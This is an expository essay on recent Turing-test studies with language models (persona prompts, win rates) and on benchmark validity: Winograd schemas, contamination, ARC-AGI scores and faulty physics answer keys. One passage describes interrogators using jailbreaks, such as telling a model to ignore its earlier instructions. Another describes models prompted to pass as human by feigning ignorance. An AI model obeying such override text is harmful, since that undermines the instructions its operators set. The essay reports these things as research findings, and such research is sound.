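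The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which fooled 33% of the judges at the Royal Society in London in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) mentions the complaint that the chatbot's designers chose this character so that judges would forgive its mistakes. A judge could excuse bad grammar because English was not the boy's first language, and gaps in his knowledge because he was young.

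A high score in such a test can mean that the program is good or that the judges are lenient. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how the same judges would score a program that ought to fail.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) entered ELIZA as a witness alongside modern LLMs. The two cognitive scientists released their first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full paper in May 2026.

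The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The machines replied after a short delay so that their speed would not give them away. The interrogator then picked the human, gave a confidence rating and explained the choice. A typical chat had about eight messages, so the interrogator asked only about four questions in each.

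The LLMs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. Their basic prompt told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

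The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Over 1,023 games, the results were as follows:

| Machine witness | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
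| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in nearly three quarters of its games. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed overall by the 30% figure from Turing's forecast, but Jones and Bergen used the stricter standard of chance, 50%.

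### Why 50% is not enough by itself

This standard is flawed because interrogators who guess at random will also give every machine a win rate of about 50%. If all the online participants who met GPT-4.5 with its persona had guessed at random, it would have won 73 or 74 of its 147 games on average. It won 111. Random guessing would produce 111 or more wins less than once in a billion tries, so carelessness cannot explain the result.

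Among the students, LLaMa with its persona won 49 of 108 games, about what coin-tossing would give. Inattention is unlikely to be the main reason, because the students picked ELIZA in only 11 of 60 games, when coin-tossing would have given about 30. They were paying enough attention to tell a person from a weak program, so their trouble with LLaMa must have had more to do with LLaMa itself.

This still does not prove that LLaMa was as convincing to them as a person was. With 108 games, the margin of error runs from about 36% to 55%, so LLaMa may have been somewhat less convincing. Hayes and Ford complained that the Turing test is designed to find no difference, and such a test is easier to pass when there are fewer games. GPT-4.5's result avoids this problem because it is far from 50%.

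If interrogators pick the machine as the human 76% of the time, they can evidently see some difference between the witnesses and are misreading it. Reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 76% of those games. Jones and Bergen accept that in one sense the model failed to be indistinguishable from people. They answer that people also differ in this respect. If two humans competed as witnesses, one of them might regularly win because of personality or writing style. On their account, interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI, and a machine can match their idea of a human better than a real person does.

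Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they thought an AI would not be so rude. ELIZA benefited in 1966 from what people expect of a therapist, but sixty years later it was helped by being unlike the polite, helpful chatbots people now know.

### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about poetry, arithmetic and chess. The participants mostly made small talk, asking in 61% of games about things like the witness's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (An interrogator could do several of these in one game.)

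Interrogators often asked about the weather or human experiences, but they did worst with these questions, probably because LLMs have learned from a great deal of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. They did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had read so far. The few people who tried these methods may also have been better interrogators in general, so it isn't clear that teaching the methods to everyone would help.

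Participants most often explained their verdicts by citing a witness's style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and the way the conversation flowed. Some just had a feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness dealt with questions, or a gap in the witness's knowledge. For example, "They didn't know something that any AI should know" was a good reason to think a witness was human. To be judged human, an LLM therefore has to hide what it knows, as Hayes and Ford complained in 1995.

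A shy young person who writes in slang has as good an excuse as Eugene Goostman for short answers and ignorance. Temtsin and colleagues make this comparison about an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time and took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games. The prompt gave GPT-4 a persona that was "young and kind of sassy", didn't know much and was "pretty bad at math".

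Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks cannot fully explain success in a three-party game, where the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. They also point out that every program needs instructions, and that an LLM without any would admit to being an AI. Their reply is partly convincing, because an interrogator with two witnesses can compare a bad answer that Goostman's judges might have forgiven with a better one. However, the human witnesses had no character to play, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like introverted 19-year-olds and use slang.

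### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games that always lasted fifteen minutes, since five minutes is short when split between two witnesses. Because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. Across 396 games, the win rates were 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. The median chat had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

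The models passed again, so time pressure alone does not explain the first result. The extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among online participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in short games to 56% in long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, although differences of this size could be due to chance. GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of time because it was a different model. The second experiment also left out the students, who had been better than the online participants at spotting each of the machines. Students could ask each other about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang, yet most of them still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students.

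### Why other tests came out differently

Other researchers' results range from complete failure to a clear pass. The largest test by far was an online game that Jannai and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched in 2023. More than 1.5 million people played it in a month, each chatting for two minutes with a single partner who was either another player or a bot. Temtsin and colleagues ran only 37 games, in New Zealand, with no time limit. They wanted to follow Turing's instructions as closely as they could, so they also ran 37 rounds of the man–woman game for comparison. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish.

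The broadest comparison is Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, on tasks ranging from conversation to naming the main colour in a picture. Most judges looked at answers that people and machines had produced beforehand, but the researchers also ran a live three-party test, which their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), describes in detail.

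The live conversations gave these results:

| Test | Set-up | Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | One partner, two minutes | Several LLMs with personas | 40% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Three-party, no time limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 1 game in 37 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three-party, up to 20 exchanges | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Never |
| Jones and Bergen | Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
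| Segersven and Henttonen | Three-party, no time limit | ChatGPT 5.2 with a prompt it wrote itself | 16 games in 36, with 3 undecided |

The two clear failures involved the oldest models in the three-party games. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed that it was a machine by refusing a question and explaining that it was an artificial intelligence program. OpenAI had trained it to do this, so its failure reflects the company's policy as much as the model's ability. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of LLaMA-3 with its safeguards turned off, interrogators no longer got every game right.

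Age cannot explain everything, though. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one interrogator in 37, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked even ELIZA as the human in nearly a quarter of games. The New Zealand interrogators were probably more careful. They took part under supervision, could go on for as long as they liked and usually needed more than five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues criticise all the online tests because participants may be answering the phone at the same time. Their experiment differs from Jones and Bergen's in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

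In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that LLMs can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". GPT-4.5 did well only after researchers had devised a persona for it. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the participants received and asked it to write a suitable prompt for an LLM. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. ChatGPT passed with its own prompt, so at least one newer model seems able to work out for itself how to appear human.

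**Language.** Segersven and Henttonen had expected it to fail. LLMs learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. In earlier imitation games without machines, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. But interrogators were right about ChatGPT in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers expressed this as an identification ratio:

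(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of 1 would mean that every interrogator was right, and 0 would mean that they did no better than chance. However, the sample is small, so the result is also compatible with a true ratio of about 0.36, at which interrogators would be right more than twice as often as wrong.

The interrogators' reasons are more informative than the final score. After each answer, they said which witness they thought was human and why. When they relied on language, the ratio was −0.35, meaning they were wrong much more often than right. They tended to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but ChatGPT used it too. One interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and based the decision on a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Interrogators did better when they considered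 whether the witness seemed to have a life and a personality (0.14), or used what they knew about the weaknesses of LLMs (0.29). Many of them had noticed a real difference in style but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as did the people who preferred GPT-4.5 to a human.

Players of the AI21 Labs game made the same mistake with spelling. They identified bots in 60% of games overall, but in only about 55% of conversations when someone commented on spelling, compared with 68% when they asked about geopolitical conflicts. Jannai and colleagues had told some of their bots to make spelling mistakes. They had also given bots invented life stories, local news and weather, and let them leave angrily if a player was offensive.

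People who share a language also form smaller communities with their own experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

**Time and number of questions.** A game's time limit is a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone questioned the machine. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than Jones and Bergen's, but interrogators asked only about five questions on average, because they had to wait for a person to write each answer and then had to record a verdict. Players in the AI21 Labs game sent four or five messages each in two minutes. The fifteen-minute games gave interrogators roughly eleven turns with each witness, more than twice as many as the Finnish games.

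Asking more questions helped judges against LLaMA-3 in the live test by Zhang and colleagues, but Jones and Bergen found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in their fifteen-minute games.

When there is only one witness, a machine's score means little unless we know how often the same interrogators judge a real person to be human. In the AI21 Labs game, players took bots for humans 40% of the time and humans for bots 27% of the time. Some people pretended to be bots for fun, which made real humans harder to recognise. Copeland prefers the three-party game, which has two witnesses, for a similar reason.

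In tests by Zhang and colleagues, judges were worse at spotting machines when they read finished conversations than when they could ask their own questions. As readers, they correctly labelled 66% of the human contributions but only 47% of the machine ones. They judged people talking to each other to be human 64% of the time, and Blenderbot, an older Meta chatbot, to be human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI. When interrogators could question GPT-3.5 themselves, they identified it as a machine every time. PARRY also benefited from being judged on transcripts, by psychiatrists in the 1970s.

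The live test differed in other ways too. The human witnesses typed on phones, so the length and timing of their answers may have revealed that they were human. The recorded conversations also covered only fixed topics, such as films and sport. Still, the result fits Shieber's argument about unpredictable questions.

Turing's rule that the witnesses must type still seems to help the machine. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue, and human judges correctly identified 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 LLMs into mixed group chats where everyone judged everyone else, and the people sometimes mistook the models for humans.

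Jones and Bergen found that judges who knew about LLMs or often used chatbots were not consistently better at telling humans from machines. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts as judges, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones.

Simple programs can identify machine answers better than people can. Zhang and colleagues trained a basic classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into two groups, to tell human answers from machine ones. It recognised 83% of machine-written picture captions without seeing the pictures, while human judges recognised 46%. In conversation, it recognised 67% of machine contributions from single sentences, while people who read the whole exchange recognised 47%. The classifier had far more labelled examples to learn from than any person did. When the researchers trained it on only the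 few examples that people had received, people did better than the classifier on captions and about as well on conversation.

LLMs vary in how well they can tell humans from machines. On *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), where a model has to say which of two conversations took place between humans, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time with no special training. The nine models that judged speech in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45%, compared with 73% for people overall. But the text results show that a machine can fool people and still leave clues that another machine can use. Anyone who calls an LLM "indistinguishable" from a human should therefore specify who or what was judging.

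### Beyond conversation

Zhang and colleagues also tried the test on tasks that involve no conversation. In one, judges saw three words that a person or a program had given for the contents of a picture, and they correctly recognised 63% of the machine answers. In another, they saw eye movements recorded from a person or generated by a program, and they recognised 50% of the machine ones. The second result is weak evidence of good imitation, because people are not used to judging eye movements. Judges did no better than chance when the researchers put the same eye movements over the wrong pictures, though they did notice when the eyes stayed fixed on one random spot.

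In picture captioning, the researchers compared how human a program seemed with its score on standard benchmarks and found little relation between the two. The program GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, for caption quality, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for human work. GPT-4 described one picture accurately but missed what made it striking to people. Imitating a person and doing the task well are different abilities in captioning, so improving one may leave the other unchanged.

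### Passing for a stranger

Bergen now thinks that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The interrogators' behaviour supports this view, since few of them tested knowledge or reasoning. A win rate can't show whether humanlike conversation is good evidence of intelligence.

The experiments do support the more limited claim that an LLM with a suitable persona can pass for human in a five-to-fifteen-minute text chat in English with a stranger who has no training in spotting machines and nothing to gain by being right. ChatGPT 5.2 did about as well in Finnish, over roughly five questions. The interrogators knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine and were trying to find it. People who meet a stranger online usually have no such warning and nobody to compare the stranger with. Jones told UC San Diego that people online should be "much less confident" that they are talking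 to a human.

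## Why do tests with fixed answers stop measuring intelligence?

Typos or slang can sway an interrogator, and a witness can dodge a hard question, as Eugene Goostman did by claiming to be young and to speak poor English. Questions with fixed answers avoid both problems because the grader checks only whether each answer is correct.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about what pronouns refer to. He called his test the Winograd schema challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an example. The best-known question asks what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something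 about how objects fit into containers to answer correctly.

Every schema is a pair of sentences like this, and the test uses one of the two at random. This defeats many simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearer noun will choose the suitcase both times, so over many questions it will do no better than random guessing. Levesque also excluded sentences that give the answer away. He ruled out one about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together, and a program could match them without understanding the sentence.

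*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis wrote most of the questions, at about three schemas an hour, and that the standard collection grew to 285 sentences. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the standard collection to 2018, at 57.1%. By November 2019 the record was 90.1%, about the same as people score.

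Language models made the difference. A model trained to predict text can compare two versions of a sentence, one with "the trophy" in place of "it" and one with "the suitcase", and pick the one it rates as more probable. Researchers improved on this by training the models further on similar problems. The group that reached 90.1% used about 44,000 such problems.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped to create the Winograd Schema Challenge, and Vid Kocijan, as a graduate student, had written the first program to do much better than chance on it. The three still concluded that solving Winograd schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the challenge would produce very clever brute-force techniques for one narrow type of sentence and no progress on understanding. Another researcher,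 Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably crack it.

The designers reasonably but wrongly assumed that any system with the knowledge their questions drew on, about space, money, manners and family life, would have much more besides, as people do. Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in the same way, arguing that a city with an orchestra and a Rembrandt probably has a great deal else. But the pronoun questions were narrow enough for a program to acquire the ability to answer them without the rest.

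Several people had suggested asking programs to explain their answers, which would have made the test harder to game. But someone would have had to judge the explanations, and the main attraction of the challenge was that it needed no judges.

### How a score can rise without the ability

Some of the Winograd questions contained shortcuts despite Levesque's rules. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that in 37 of the standard 273 questions, a word hinted at the right answer by association, as "fast" hints at "racecar". The best system of the time, a combination of 14 language models, got 84% of these right but only 61% of the others. Its overall score was 64%, so the hints had raised it by only about three points. More importantly, the hints show that even experts who try to keep such shortcuts out of a test can miss some.

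Training aimed at the test had a larger effect. Kocijan raised the record from 64% to 72.5% in May 2019, mainly by training a language model on other pronoun problems. This is no more dishonest than a student practising on old exam papers. But an exam score is meant to measure ability beyond the exam itself, and it does so less well after this kind of practice.

A score can also rise through contamination, when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. This is hard to avoid once a benchmark is on the internet. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems in 2024, matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets, so contamination explained very little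 of their scores.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, and a reader who saw only that score could not correct for the error.

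Even an accurate average score can hide a model's inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions grouped in families of four. One task was to count the mugs in the front of a picture that had no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they got every question in a family right 85.8% of the time. That is roughly what random slips would produce, since 0.97 to the fourth power is about 0.89. But a person who can count mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in the next, and we tend to assume the same of a machine with a high score.

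Psychologists would call all of these problems threats to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have clear questions and a perfect answer key and still lack construct validity, as the Winograd challenge did. To establish it, test designers have to define the ability, show that the questions sample it fairly, and check that scores correlate with other signs of the same ability and don't depend on irrelevant factors.

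For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many claimed to measure abstract qualities such as "reasoning", which have no agreed definition, and only about 16% of the 445 included statistical tests for comparing models. A two-point difference between models on a reasoning benchmark without such tests may be noise, and even if it is real, it may not be a difference in reasoning.

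### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that even well-written questions measured skill at particular tasks. He considered such skill weak evidence of intelligence, because a programmer can build in the necessary knowledge or a company can supply practically unlimited practice. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat someone who learned the rules last month, even though the beginner may be better at learning.

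Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out some weights, it amounts to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test goes beyond anything the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs start with 10 units of prior knowledge each and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990. Their totals are 100 and 1,000, so the first is ten times as intelligent with respect to this task. Ned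 Block's table of stored conversations would score zero, however well it talked, because no conversation would be new to it.

One can accept efficient learning as a useful measure of intelligence without accepting it as a definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that everything we call intelligence comes down to efficient learning but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet's formula also can't be calculated exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output.

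Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is a simple one of the same type:

1. In the first example, the input has a green shape of four squares on the left and a blue shape of two squares on the right. The output has only the green shape.
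2. In the second, the input has a green shape of three squares on the left, a yellow one of one square in the middle and a red one of six squares on the right. The output has only the red shape.
3. The new input has a red shape of two squares on the left, a blue one of five squares in the middle and a green one of three squares on the right.

"Keep the green shape" and "keep the shape on the left" both fit the first example but not the second. "Keep the biggest shape" fits both examples, so the answer is a grid with only the blue shape. The solver has to draw the whole grid, and one wrong square makes the answer wrong.

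The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so all test-takers start with roughly the same prior knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits how much experience a test-taker can draw on. The puzzles used for scoring stay hidden so that nobody can memorise the answers.

### Three versions of ARC

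AI systems took longer to do well on ARC than on most benchmarks. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Four years later OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a comparable set, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder version in March 2025 and a very different one a year later.

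| Version | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 77% for online workers, 98% for science and engineering graduates | 20% in 2020; 87.5% in December 2024; 96.0% in early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | 24% in the 2025 contest; 84.6% in early 2026; 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 100%, by definition of the scale | 0.51% at launch; 7.78% in July; 62.7% or 99.9% in September; 81.2% or 100% in December, depending on the set-up |

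The early 2026 scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey that also reports that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in running cost. The winner of the 2025 contest, whose results appear in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), spent about 20 cents per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reached 84.6% a few months later, cost nearly $14 per puzzle.

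*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in a contest whose winning programs run offline. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. An entry on the public leaderboard reached 35.69% using a model with 76 million parameters and no earlier training. The model is thousands of times smaller than the leading language models and presumably knows only about coloured grids, yet it beat the previous year's winning score, though on a different set of puzzles. Accuracy on ARC puzzles is a skill that people can build into a program, as they can other skills.

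Contamination also affected the ARC puzzles. Their files store each colour as a digit, such as 3 for green. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, reports that models used the right colours for these digits without being told the code. They must have learned it from ARC data. The models were therefore already familiar with the format of a test that was meant to be new to them, although knowing the code doesn't solve a hidden puzzle.

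ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the game by playing it. The design paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

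The human standard comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, the foundation took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that level's median. The median excludes people who gave up on the level, so the standard is somewhat higher than an average person's performance.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best general model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two of the strongest models available in May were still below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Scores then rose sharply, and a good part of the rise was not due to the models.

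The reason was the harness, the software that passes a model its observations and keeps its notes. The foundation's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning between moves. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own system.

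ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. The runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, respectively. The foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

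A developer can choose which number in each of these pairs to publicize. OpenAI's announcement highlighted Astra's 99.9%, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game on which the first model scored below 80, and kept the better result. They disclosed this rule, but people got only one first attempt.

The 99.9% still seems the fairer comparison with people, who can also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because everyone gets the same one. Neither score measures how much the model had to learn before it played the games. Chollet's formula divides by all relevant prior knowledge and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions from the first move onward. That leaves out the training, which for a leading model includes more text than a person could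 read in thousands of lifetimes. Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than people do, but it hasn't been shown to learn more efficiently by Chollet's definition.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different objection, that ARC may measure little beyond aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This is more likely because the foundation looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Since designers choose tasks that current systems fail, low scores on a new version are poor evidence of how far machines are from people in general. ARC Prize is also cautious about high scores, and calls Astra's result a major milestone but not AGI because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

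### When the answer key is wrong

Scores can also be too low, as became clear in 2026 for some well-known benchmarks. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, and Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?* that the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better. Physicists who used these models in their own work found this odd.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), John Sous and his colleagues at Yale University had physicists check 250 questions from four benchmarks on which every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In 143 cases, the question or the reference answer was defective. In 95, the model's answer was right and the grading program had wrongly rejected it. The model was wrong in only 12. Including two more benchmarks, which the physicists checked in a different way, the total was 19 model errors in 308 cases.

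Graders can mark correct answers wrong. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, with a fourth ball on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and gave no marks. Other errors are in the questions themselves. A typical defective question asked for the energy of a quantum system to three decimal places without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

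The team corrected the marking, repaired the questions it could on two benchmarks and dropped the remaining flawed ones. The table below shows its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is the average number of questions answered correctly per attempt, which is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Score before → after | Correct answers before → after |
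|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 27 → 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 75 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 96 → 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 31 → 43 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 23 → 47 |

The scores all rose, but for different reasons. On PRISM-Physics, the model had been giving correct answers all along, and it got credit for five times as many once people marked them properly. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the number of correct answers hardly changed, and the score rose because 86 defective questions were removed. Removing them was right, since a question with a wrong answer key can't measure what the model knows. However, on this benchmark the physicists checked only the questions the model had failed. Any defective questions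 it had passed are still included, so 78.7% may be a little too high.

CritPt gives the strongest evidence that test scores can understate a model's ability. Its official answers are secret, so the physicists worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol got 82.6% of those right with the questions as originally worded. The remaining 14 problems might be harder, but even if the model failed all of them, it would score about 66% overall, twice its published score.

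Older benchmarks also have wrong answer keys. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam that developers have used for years to compare models. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and examined 69 where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Errors in just over 1% of the questions would not have mattered when models were getting half of them wrong, but they account for a large share of the remaining gap when the best models are only a few points short of full marks.

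A group of theoretical physicists (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid these problems by writing new questions. *TheoPhysEval* collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. The group wanted answers that are easy to check and impossible to guess, so they set a value for every quantity in a formula to make the answer a number. One problem adapts a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four. An author of the original paper took about a day to solve it, and the team thinks other experts would have needed several.

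GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with access to the web, at an average cost of $2.33 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Three other models solved between 21 and 34, and sometimes made mistakes an expert would notice at once. Two of these models found the right black-hole paper but copied its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

Astra's score was lower at first because several of its correct answers were marked wrong. The team went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems and found that the errors were in the specialists' solutions. Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. It asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

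The team mainly rechecked solutions when the model disagreed with them, so if a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, it would have counted as correct. Two people rarely arrive at the same wrong number to several digits, but some of the specialists had used AI tools, so their mistakes and Astra's may not have been entirely independent. Chandra and colleagues accept that using these tools could also have leaked some answers. They ran each model only once, so a difference of two or three problems means little.

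Chandra and colleagues call these hard calculations with known methods "turn-the-crank" problems. Their result shows that a machine can now do them about as well as the best specialists, and in far more fields than any one specialist. It also shows why such a test is hard to keep going. A fixed answer key is easy to use as long as the people who wrote it know more than the candidate, but once the candidate starts finding errors in the key, someone has to settle every disagreement by hand.

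### Gaming or progress?

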